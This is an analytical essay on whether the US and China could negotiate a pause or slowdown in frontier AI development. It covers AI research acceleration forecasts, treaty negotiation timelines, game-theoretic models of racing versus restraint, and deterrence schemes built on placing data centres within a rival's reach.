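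Stopping would be expensive, but governments can overrule companies. Garekar reports that the June suspension kept two of Anthropic's best models off the market for a couple of weeks, and that the White House used export control law because no AI safety law existed. Commercial pressure can also favour caution. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reminded the companies that they face massive liability if their products enable a seriously damaging cyberattack. According to ABC News, data centres have become so unpopular that politicians in both American parties are distancing themselves from them, although Trump still supports them.

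A slowdown would not make existing data centres worthless either. In a commentary on Plan A, the news site Semafor argues that today's AI could support years of innovation and growth, and that the world would need more data centres to get the full benefit. Investors would mainly lose the earnings they expect from future models, which may be a large part of what they have paid for.

### What the company heads have said

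Amodei has changed his position more than any other company head. In a January essay, he saw room only for a "slight moderation" of AI development. Democracies would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies for a few years and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. In June Amodei still proposed no halt, but he wanted the American government to require tests of the most powerful models and to have the authority to block dangerous ones, while a coalition of democracies outcompeted the autocracies.

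But in the same month his company, Anthropic, wrote that a verified pause was not "necessarily impossible in principle", and that it expected to join one if other developers near the frontier did. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as an example of successful verification, but warned that such systems took decades to build and that the world does not have that long. By September Amodei was calling for a joint slowdown and for negotiations with authoritarian powers, including China.

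In September he said he had become convinced over the previous few months that the risks required more prudence, as Isaac reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026). That is a stronger reason to want a slowdown, but it doesn't answer the question he raised in January of how anyone would persuade authoritarian states to join. The change is also smaller than it first appears, because he is asking for slower progress, not a stop.

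At Davos in January, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to join. He replied, "I think so," according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Sceptics doubt that the other companies would all be willing. In July he made a more practical proposal, Semafor reports. Developers would share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch, and the frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown if major risks emerged.

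Sacks responded to the September appeal by saying that companies frightened by their own models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Anthropic agrees that a single lab could pause immediately, but expects that this would mainly change who is in the lead. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies the chips, dismisses the risks as overblown.

### Three groups with one verdict

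Some people say the race will go on because they want it to. Trump believes that the United States is ahead and intends to keep it there. The rivalry argument is enough for him, and he takes it to mean that America should not stop. His view supports the claim that nobody can stop the race only because an agreement would need the American president's consent. A president with other views could remove that obstacle, at least on the American side. The diffusion argument doesn't help people in this group because it makes winning look less valuable, and they see the money as a benefit of the race.

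Others fear the race but think stopping it is impossible, or nearly so. Amodei held this view in January, and Amir and Goldstein hold it now. The rivalry argument alone isn't enough to support their view, because the rivals could still stop together, which they would welcome. They must also believe that no terms would suit both governments, that knowledge has spread too far, that financial interests would block a deal at home, or that nobody could enforce one. Amir relies on the spread of knowledge and on distrust. Goldstein emphasises the difficulty of inspection and China's attitude, as he thinks its interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. Evidence that inspections work, or that Beijing is serious, should therefore make him less pessimistic. Even now he thinks a collective effort may be worth making despite the steep odds.

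A third group sees no need to stop the race, because its members do not expect superintelligence, or do not expect it to be all-powerful. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, disputes that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found Plan A so implausible that he was not sure where to start. Pethokoukis, in *Superintelligence soon* (2026), calls one of the plan's key premises "plainly absurd", though he objects mainly to its economics. People with such views would reject a halt even if it were easy to arrange, so they need none of the four arguments.

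Some people combine this view with the rivalry argument. Trump has said both that whoever wins AI wins and that robots are not going to take over the world. These are compatible, since AI could decide a war or dominate an economy while remaining under human control. But the less powerful someone expects AI to become, the less they should expect a country to lose by falling a few years behind.

The technologist Ramez Naam doubts that AI can improve itself explosively. He has said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could advance very fast, that people might lose control of it, and that it might then act against them.

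## How soon superintelligence comes, and whether it comes at all

The closer superintelligence is, the stronger governments' reason to stop the race soon, and the less time they have to arrange it. The same forecast can therefore support opposite verdicts. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 may conclude that governments must act at once, or that they have already missed their chance.

Waiting also makes control harder, because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number of chips a developer needs. If the computation required kept falling by two-thirds a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a training run that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^21 operations ten years from now. Sixteen H100s, the most their draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored, could finish it in about three days.

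Nobody knows whether methods can improve that quickly for a decade. If superintelligence is late because they improve slowly, developers will still need huge numbers of chips, which inspectors can count. But if methods improve quickly and superintelligence is late because it is very hard to build, many more people will be able to make AI that is dangerous without being superintelligent, and a limit will be much harder to enforce.

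### The evidence from inside the companies

The most important recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

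Doubling the speed of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of each researcher, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She starts from the fact that AI improves through both more training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than usual and overall progress doubles, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods requires researchers' labour and also compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labour has sped up, then:

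speed-up in labour = (speed-up in methods)²

That gives a figure between four and nine. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

It is unclear whether the speed-up in AI research will compound. Ramez Naam expects steeply diminishing returns to prevent runaway acceleration, whereas METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The measurement is also uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the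 evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can only partly check the reasoning.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

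The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one score. In August the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. The leading developer's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score. METR used an internal Anthropic version of this index for its main estimate.

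### Forecasts that keep moving

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when AI would become an "automated coder", meaning that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. They extrapolated three things: the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, the revenue of the leading company, and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. The last was their favourite. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so they subtracted 1 and assumed that the remainder doubles at a steady rate:

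months to go = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20, which give about 21 months, or May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date moves to November 2027. If AI speeds up programmers by a factor of only 1.2, the top of the range in an earlier METR study, the date moves to May 2029. METR thought that study's results were biased downwards. All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging.

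Less than three months later, the team changed its mind. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's findings to calculate that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The team also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

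They tried several methods again. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their August model that matched METR's estimate, the middle result was February 2027. Adding an estimate of how small the speed-up had been in May pushed the date later. These results agree fairly well but are far from independent, because much of the data comes from one company and they call METR's report their biggest single source of evidence. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of the methods will be wrong together.

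The team's record gives reasons both to take its forecasts seriously and to treat them with caution. In January, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had moved their forecast for superintelligence back to about 2034. By July he was telling an interviewer that AI would probably take over all AI research by the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A government that had planned around the January forecast would have lost several years of preparation time before the end of the year.

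Most forecasters, however, have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's own earlier scenario, also overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later raised the figure to 75%.

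Other people who take superintelligence seriously accept the direction of November's forecasts but not the date. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a wider range of dates for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, with a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

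### AI as a normal technology

An earlier date for superintelligence would not do much to change some sceptics' minds. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Researchers may improve AI methods quickly, but it takes time for companies to turn those methods into reliable products and for people to reorganise their work around them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of advanced AI by fairly ordinary means, such as audits and monitoring. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build AI.

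A reader who installs AI systems for a living made a similar point in response to Plan A. He argued that liability, procurement, tacit knowledge and office politics delay adoption, and that greater intelligence doesn't remove them. In his experience, companies have needed more people to deploy AI as models have become more capable.

The November figures are compatible with all of this because they come from AI companies, where AI is unusually easy to adopt. The staff understand the tools and can test most of their ideas on a computer. Kokotajlo argues that AI's inefficiency at learning from examples matters less in AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data. AI could transform research at a few companies while hospitals and law firms changed slowly.

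Slow adoption is reassuring only if AI has to spread widely before it becomes dangerous. Alexander accepts that adoption is hard. Once AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, he sees an even chance that it will take ten years or more to do half of them, but also an even chance that it will surpass the top human geniuses in most fields within four years. On these figures, superhuman AI would usually appear while businesses were still adopting earlier AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an AI in a laboratory has little power until people connect it to the world, so the dispute is about what an AI could do from inside the laboratory.

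Timothy B. Lee traces his disagreement with Plan A to an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people, like him, who don't. Each side finds its own view so intuitive that the other side's seems baffling. METR's measurements may give Lee reason to expect very capable AI sooner than he had, but they can't show how much such an AI could accomplish. His disagreement doesn't depend on when it arrives, so better forecasts won't resolve it.

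### Buterin's diagnosis

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he thinks the disagreement over Plan A is mainly about how fast and how far AI will progress. He notes that critics call the plan naive about human cooperation, but don't think it naive to assume that the arrival of superintelligence will go well by default. They also call the plan a threat to freedom, but don't seem to fear the power that superintelligence would give its owners. Buterin thinks this attitude makes sense if AI is a normal technology, but not if superintelligence is possible by 2030 and almost certain by 2040.

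Buterin's own position depends on how fast AI progresses. If he were confident that AI was a normal technology, he would join Plan A's detractors. If he were confident that superintelligence would arrive in 2030, he would move closer to its supporters, because he would consider every alternative even more naive. He doesn't know which is true, so he suggests that the two sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown. The same article argues for taking Plan A seriously but accepts that the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

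But many people accept rapid progress and still reject the plan. Friedman objects that the two governments have no bargain worth keeping, and that objection doesn't depend on slow progress. Kyle Corbitt finds the scenario technically plausible but politically naive. He can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country in 2030, least of all if Canada were chosen because it would be an easy target for the United States. Nate Soares of MIRI agrees with the AI Futures Project on much but doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, and his best hope for the plan is that it might frighten leaders into a full halt.

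Alexander is an even clearer case, since he helped write Plan A. He estimates that if the United States decided today that it wanted a pause and approached China, the talks would have a 15% chance of producing a well-designed pause that satisfied both countries and most people who work on AI safety. His doubts about the diplomacy don't come from thinking AI is a normal technology.

One reader of the same article suggested that a pause might be worthwhile even without superintelligence, to give governments time to agree on rules against releasing models that could enable mass cyberattacks.

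Buterin's diagnosis therefore largely explains why people disagree over whether anyone should try to stop the race, but it explains much less of the disagreement over whether they would succeed. A sceptic who came to expect superintelligence in 2030 would probably want a deal more strongly, but could remain just as doubtful about Beijing, inspections or Congress. The pace of AI progress does directly affect the chance of success in one way, by setting the deadline.

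### A calendar for a deal

Past treaties give a rough idea of how long a deal might take. American and Russian negotiators completed New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in about one year, from spring 2009 to April 2010. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took six years, from 1981 to 1987, including more than a year without talks after the Soviet delegation walked out. START I took nine years, from 1982 to 1991. New START was quick partly because its negotiators could adapt START I's inspection rules, and negotiators of an AI treaty would have nothing comparable.

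Suppose that after the signing, the parties need another one to two years to build and install the equipment for checking compliance. Talks might open in January 2027, or in January 2029, when the next American president takes office. The deal would then begin to work in January of these years:

| Negotiating time | Talks open in 2027 | Talks open in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year, like New START | 2029–2030 | 2031–2032 |
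| 6 years, like the INF Treaty | 2034–2035 | 2036–2037 |
| 9 years, like START I | 2037–2038 | 2039–2040 |

If superintelligence arrives at the start of 2028, all these deals would come too late. If it arrives at the start of 2032, only a deal as quick as New START would come in time. Opening talks in 2027 would leave two or three years to spare, while waiting for the next president would leave one year at most. If it arrives in 2040, even a negotiation as slow as START I could finish in time, though starting in 2029 would leave a year or less.

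Building the equipment during the talks would help, but the slower negotiations would still end too late. A six-year negotiation that began in 2027 would end in January 2033, a year too late if superintelligence arrived in 2032. A one-year negotiation would end in January 2028, just as superintelligence arrived in the earliest case.

The deadline for a deal may also come before superintelligence does. A deal meant to prevent an intelligence explosion has to be in force before AI takes over AI research, which Lifland and colleagues now expect in 2027. If they are right, an ordinary treaty negotiation could not finish in time.

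But governments can gain time by pausing first and negotiating afterwards. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they discussed a ban. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The three countries signed a partial ban in 1963. Lifland and colleagues want something similar for AI, ideally a pause by the whole industry followed by an international agreement. Plan A's first stop would serve the same purpose.

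A pause of this kind would have to begin before the equipment for checking it was ready. If superintelligence is due in 2028, stopping the race would require both governments, or the companies themselves, to hold back for a while without being sure that their rivals are doing the same.

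## Whether restraint serves each state's own interest

A government with time to negotiate still has to decide whether holding back would make it safer or only help its rival win. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a precise way to compare these two outcomes.

### When racing stops paying

People who think nobody can stop the race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept silent. In the AI version, each government would rather race if its rival holds back, because it will win, and would also rather race if its rival races, because otherwise it will lose. Both would prefer that neither raced, but neither has a reason to keep a promise to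 stop.

In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each government still wants to race if the other races, but prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The obstacle to a deal is therefore doubt about whether the rival will hold back, rather than the temptation to cheat.

Which game the two governments are playing depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose that a state racing alone wins a prize worth W with probability 1 − p, and causes a catastrophe that costs it D with probability p. If both states hold back, each gets S. Holding back is the better reply to a rival's restraint when

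S > (1 − p)W − pD

which rearranges to

p > (W − S) ÷ (W + D)

Suppose a government values a race that goes well at 10, restraint at 6 and catastrophe at −30. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance of catastrophe is above (10 − 6) ÷ (10 + 30), or 10%. If it values catastrophe at −10 instead, the threshold rises to 20%. These figures are invented, but they show that a government can reject the race out of self-interest even if it thinks the race would probably go well.

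The table gives one state's average payoff at two levels of danger, with D at 30. It assumes that losing to the rival is worth 0, that two racing states are equally likely to win, and that a second racer adds no danger.

| Chance of catastrophe | This state's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | 6 | −1.5 |
| 5% | Race | 8 | 3.25 |
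| 20% | Hold back | 6 | −6 |
| 20% | Race | 2 | −2 |

At 5%, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each does best by matching its rival's choice, so they face an assurance game.

The threshold also depends on S, the value of mutual restraint. If a halt reduced S to 0, the threshold would rise from 10% to 25%. A slowdown that let both countries keep profiting from AI would therefore be easier to justify on selfish grounds than a halt that did not.

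*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that the formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race. Nobody loses if both sides hold back. An American who dreads a Chinese victory may need more assurance that China has stopped, but once he has it, the dread alone gives him no reason to race.

### Why two frightened states might race anyway

Mutual racing is still an equilibrium when the danger of catastrophe is 20%, meaning that neither state can do better by changing course alone. On the table's assumptions, this is true at any level of danger short of certain catastrophe. Mutual racing can stop being an equilibrium only if a second racer makes catastrophe more likely. If one racer creates a 10% danger, a state whose rival is racing does better by staying out only if joining would raise the danger above about 23%. Fear of losing raises that threshold, to 40% if the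 payoff from losing is −10 instead of 0.

A state also has to act without being sure what its rival will do. If it puts the danger at 20%, it should hold back when it thinks the rival is more likely than not to be holding back. At 15% it needs to be about 68% sure, and at 30% only about 30% sure. Inspectors therefore don't have to be infallible, and the greater the danger governments see, the more uncertainty they can tolerate.

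Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar switch in a model they built at RAND. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace people in most mental work. Cautious development becomes an equilibrium when

shared cost of acceleration > extra chance of coming first × advantage of coming first

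In every version they analysed, though, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. They also modelled countries choosing repeatedly until one develops AGI. If the advantage of coming first exceeds the shared loss, cooperation is harder to sustain when AGI seems close, because the profits from cautious development in the meantime matter less. Short timelines then make a deal less attractive, and they also leave less time to negotiate one.

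Both of these models treat the choice of speed as fixed or nearly so. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When it is high, only pacing is, so a company that pauses first can count on its rival to pause too, because the rival also wants to survive. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. But pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide their latest models for a while, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts.

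*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, models two companies that each suspect the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. If it is high, two rational companies almost always stop. Better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a company that can quickly see its rival stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is fast enough. An incomplete inspection system might therefore do less good than its designers expect.

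### A leader and a laggard

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race in which one state is ahead, rather than assuming the two are equals. Each state chooses once between pausing and racing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe win at 1 and ask how bad catastrophe must be, on that scale, before a state prefers to pause.

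One game-theoretic analysis of a race between two states finds four possible situations. Both states pause if a catastrophe would do enough harm, and both race if it would do little enough. Between these extremes, they may face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. Or the leader may pause while the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Pausing becomes more attractive when winning brings a smaller advantage over the loser, and when a lead in capability doesn't guarantee victory.

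In the paper's winner-takes-all case with little uncertainty, the formulas in the appendix imply that two equal states will each pause if the other does, as long as catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one state instead has an 88% chance of winning, it will match the other's pause however mild the catastrophe, but the laggard will match the leader's pause only if catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

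The authors acknowledge that real competition unfolds over time, may involve more than two states, and allows for middle courses such as developing AI more carefully. Their model also treats each state as a single rational actor, whereas an American president must also consider elections. The model therefore shows that a pause can serve a state's interest, but not that it does now. The authors cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes, mostly from the United States and its allies, as evidence that fear of losing control is growing. But *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language summary from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, concedes that present investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

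### The trap in winning

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a stronger conclusion. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know it. A rival would then have good reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project succeeded. An AI able to overwhelm any army would also be disastrous if its owner lost control of it, and the very fast progress needed to produce such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the owner kept control, the few people who commanded the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so winning the race might end democracy in the United States.

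They argue that a state can't avoid these risks by keeping its project secret. If foreign spies can get into the project, the rival keeps up by stealing from it, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is still the better choice. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. But an agreement that reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the decision.

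They conclude that even weak assurance that a rival will hold back might be enough to make restraint worthwhile. In their illustrative game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But this result depends on the assumption that winning alone is worth very little, which someone who is confident of controlling superintelligence will not accept.

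In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist James Fearon disputes the other half of the case for racing. He doubts that even superintelligence would stop nuclear powers from being vulnerable to one another. A country that can destroy a few of an invader's cities remains dangerous to invade, and it could get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling small nuclear devices across the border. If he is right, coming first is worth less than racers think. In the first example, lowering the prize from 10 to 7 reduces the threshold from 10% to under 3%. Karl Mueller replies in effect, in the same collection, that leaders act on what they believe, so fear that a rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence could be enough to provoke an attack.

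So racing looks dangerous if superintelligence would be decisive, and less rewarding if it wouldn't. A government could still favor racing if it expects a large but limited advantage and trusts its engineers. Katzke and Futerman observe that most American politicians want a general technological lead, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

### Relative power and broken promises

In all these models, a state's payoff depends mainly on its own outcome. But governments also care how they compare with their rivals. A government that cared only about that would regard a catastrophe that destroyed both countries as a draw, and would race however great the danger. Real governments also want to survive, but the more they care about relative power, the less they value a deal that strengthens the other side. If that concern lowers the value of mutual restraint from 6 to 2 in the first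 example, the threshold doubles to 20%.

A harder problem is that the balance of power may shift after the signing. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that rational states can nearly always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, because war brings losses to both sides. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 100, the stronger has an 80% chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses of 10 in the fighting. War is then worth 70 to the stronger state and 10 to the weaker, so both prefer any settlement that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90, which is called the bargaining range.

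States can miss this range because they hide what they know. Fearon cites the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct Russia without revealing its plans, and Russia would have had no reason to believe it anyway. Governments whose companies keep their best models secret might misjudge each other in the same way.

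States can also fail to agree because they can't bind themselves to keep a deal, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. If the weaker state will grow until the odds of winning a war are even, the range will then run from 40 to 60, and nothing it promises today will prevent it from demanding new terms. If most of the benefits lie in the future, the stronger state does better to fight now for 70 than to wait for 60 at most. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars and conflicts over anything that affects future bargaining power. Chips and algorithms clearly affect that power. A country that publishes its algorithms under a deal can't take them back when the deal ends.

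The objection that power will shift is the strongest reply to the game models, because it applies even when both governments fear catastrophe and inspectors catch every violation. But the race also creates a commitment problem, since a country about to build superintelligence can't convincingly promise not to use it against its rival. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that this creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A sceptic who rejects a deal because power will shift has to compare that deal with a race in which power might shift faster.

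### Is there a deal that both sides would accept?

Friedman objects that the Plan A terms most attractive to Beijing would repel Washington, and vice versa, which in effect means that no deal would be acceptable to both. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, shows how much Washington would concede. The American share of the world's AI compute would fall from about 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from about 8% to 20%. The American lead would shrink from tenfold to less than twofold, and everyone would have the same published algorithms.

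Washington would more readily accept a deal that preserved the ten-to-one American lead. But Friedman notes that the Chinese Communist Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to staying in power, so it would have strong reasons to refuse a deal that kept China permanently behind.

Supporters can answer that the bargaining range widens as leaders' fear of AI grows. In the first example, suppose that the two countries could divide the total value of mutual restraint, 12, however they liked. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning and the danger is only 1%, racing is worth about 7.6 to the United States and 1.7 to China, so the United States would demand nearly two-thirds of the total. If the danger is 20%, racing is worth 0.4 to the United States and −4.4 to China, and almost any division would be better for both than racing. To that extent, the dispute over the bargaining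 range is about how dangerous leaders think AI is.

Fear can't solve the whole problem, however, because what China received under Plan A would strengthen its position in every later dispute. Forethought worries that if the deal collapsed and the race resumed, these gains would leave China much better placed to win. Forethought still judges that Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance, but would like a version that preserved more of the current balance of power.

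### Who wants a deal more?

Kokotajlo expects the country that is behind to want a deal more than the leader does, but in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard is more reluctant. They differ because they consider different terms. A pause in the model preserves the gap, so a laggard that agrees to one gives up its best chance of overtaking and will probably lose the race safely. Plan A, by contrast, would narrow the gap. In the model's formulas, cutting the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 50% lowers the laggard's threshold for agreeing from 3.6 to 1.6, but raises the leader's from zero to 1.6. This is an instance of Friedman's dilemma, though with both thresholds at 1.6, two sufficiently frightened governments could still agree.

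Critics of Plan A also doubt that China expects to fall behind. Its best models trail America's by months, but it leads in batteries, drones, industrial robots and electricity generation. Chinese leaders would want such an intrusive deal only if they believed that the gap in AI will last and is large enough for America to dominate. They would have to reach this view within a few years, and the leaders of a rising and confident power may not, even if it is true.

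Supporters reply that if China catches up, Washington will have more reason to want a deal. That may be so, but each government could also keep believing it will win. If Washington puts its chances at 80% and Beijing puts its own at 60%, their estimates add up to 140%, and each will demand more than the other thinks it deserves. Uncertainty about who is ahead makes a deal easier only if it makes both sides less confident.

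### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A tries to solve the commitment problem through mutually assured compute destruction. If each side could quickly destroy what the other had built since the deal, neither would need to fear the other's growth so much. In Forethought's account, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. Chip factories and robots would also be in vulnerable zones, because a state that cheated could otherwise use them to rebuild.

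Forethought mainly worries that nobody would carry out the threat to destroy a cheat's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, a country doesn't strike because it expects the other to strike back. Here, the same fear would protect the cheat, because a country that attacked would lose its own data centres and much of its industry in return. The cheat might also have already copied its models to safety. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because each side would keep some older chips in storage, and if only those survived, China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

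If a state broke the agreement, the others might have no time to deliberate. By Forethought's figures, there would be so much compute by 2040 that an intelligence explosion might take a single day instead of the year it would once have taken. Forethought suggests, as one remedy, programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb a cheating state's data centres without waiting for human approval. Governments that distrust AI enough to sign Plan A may find that hard to accept.

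Friedman worries that a government would strike too readily. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because submarines and other hidden forces can survive a first attack, so a government that receives an alarming report can wait before responding. The data centres would be exposed, and a government that expected to lose them would be tempted to seize or destroy its rival's first, or to use its own for forbidden research while it still could. False alarms would be especially dangerous because a violation would be harder to confirm than a missile launch, which radar can detect. Experts might argue for weeks about whether a training run had broken the rules.

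Both worries could prove right. A government might refuse to wreck its own economy over a disputed training run but still attack its rival's data centres at the start of a war over Taiwan.

Forethought leans towards a different order, in which governments would first stop building chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If that proved unsafe, they could add compute later, which would be much easier than persuading anyone to destroy it. Each side would also have fewer chips and data centres for the other to threaten, but better methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

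## What Washington and Beijing have shown of their willingness

Game theory can show when restraint would serve a government, but not whether the government believes it would. The best evidence of that is what the American and Chinese governments have signed, said and refused. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed to keep talking about AI, but neither has publicly offered the other a limit on developing it.

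### From Beijing to Washington

The May summit largely avoided AI. It led to a Board of Trade, where the two sides could bargain over "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, took the phrase to mean that the board would not cover advanced chips, AI or export controls. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

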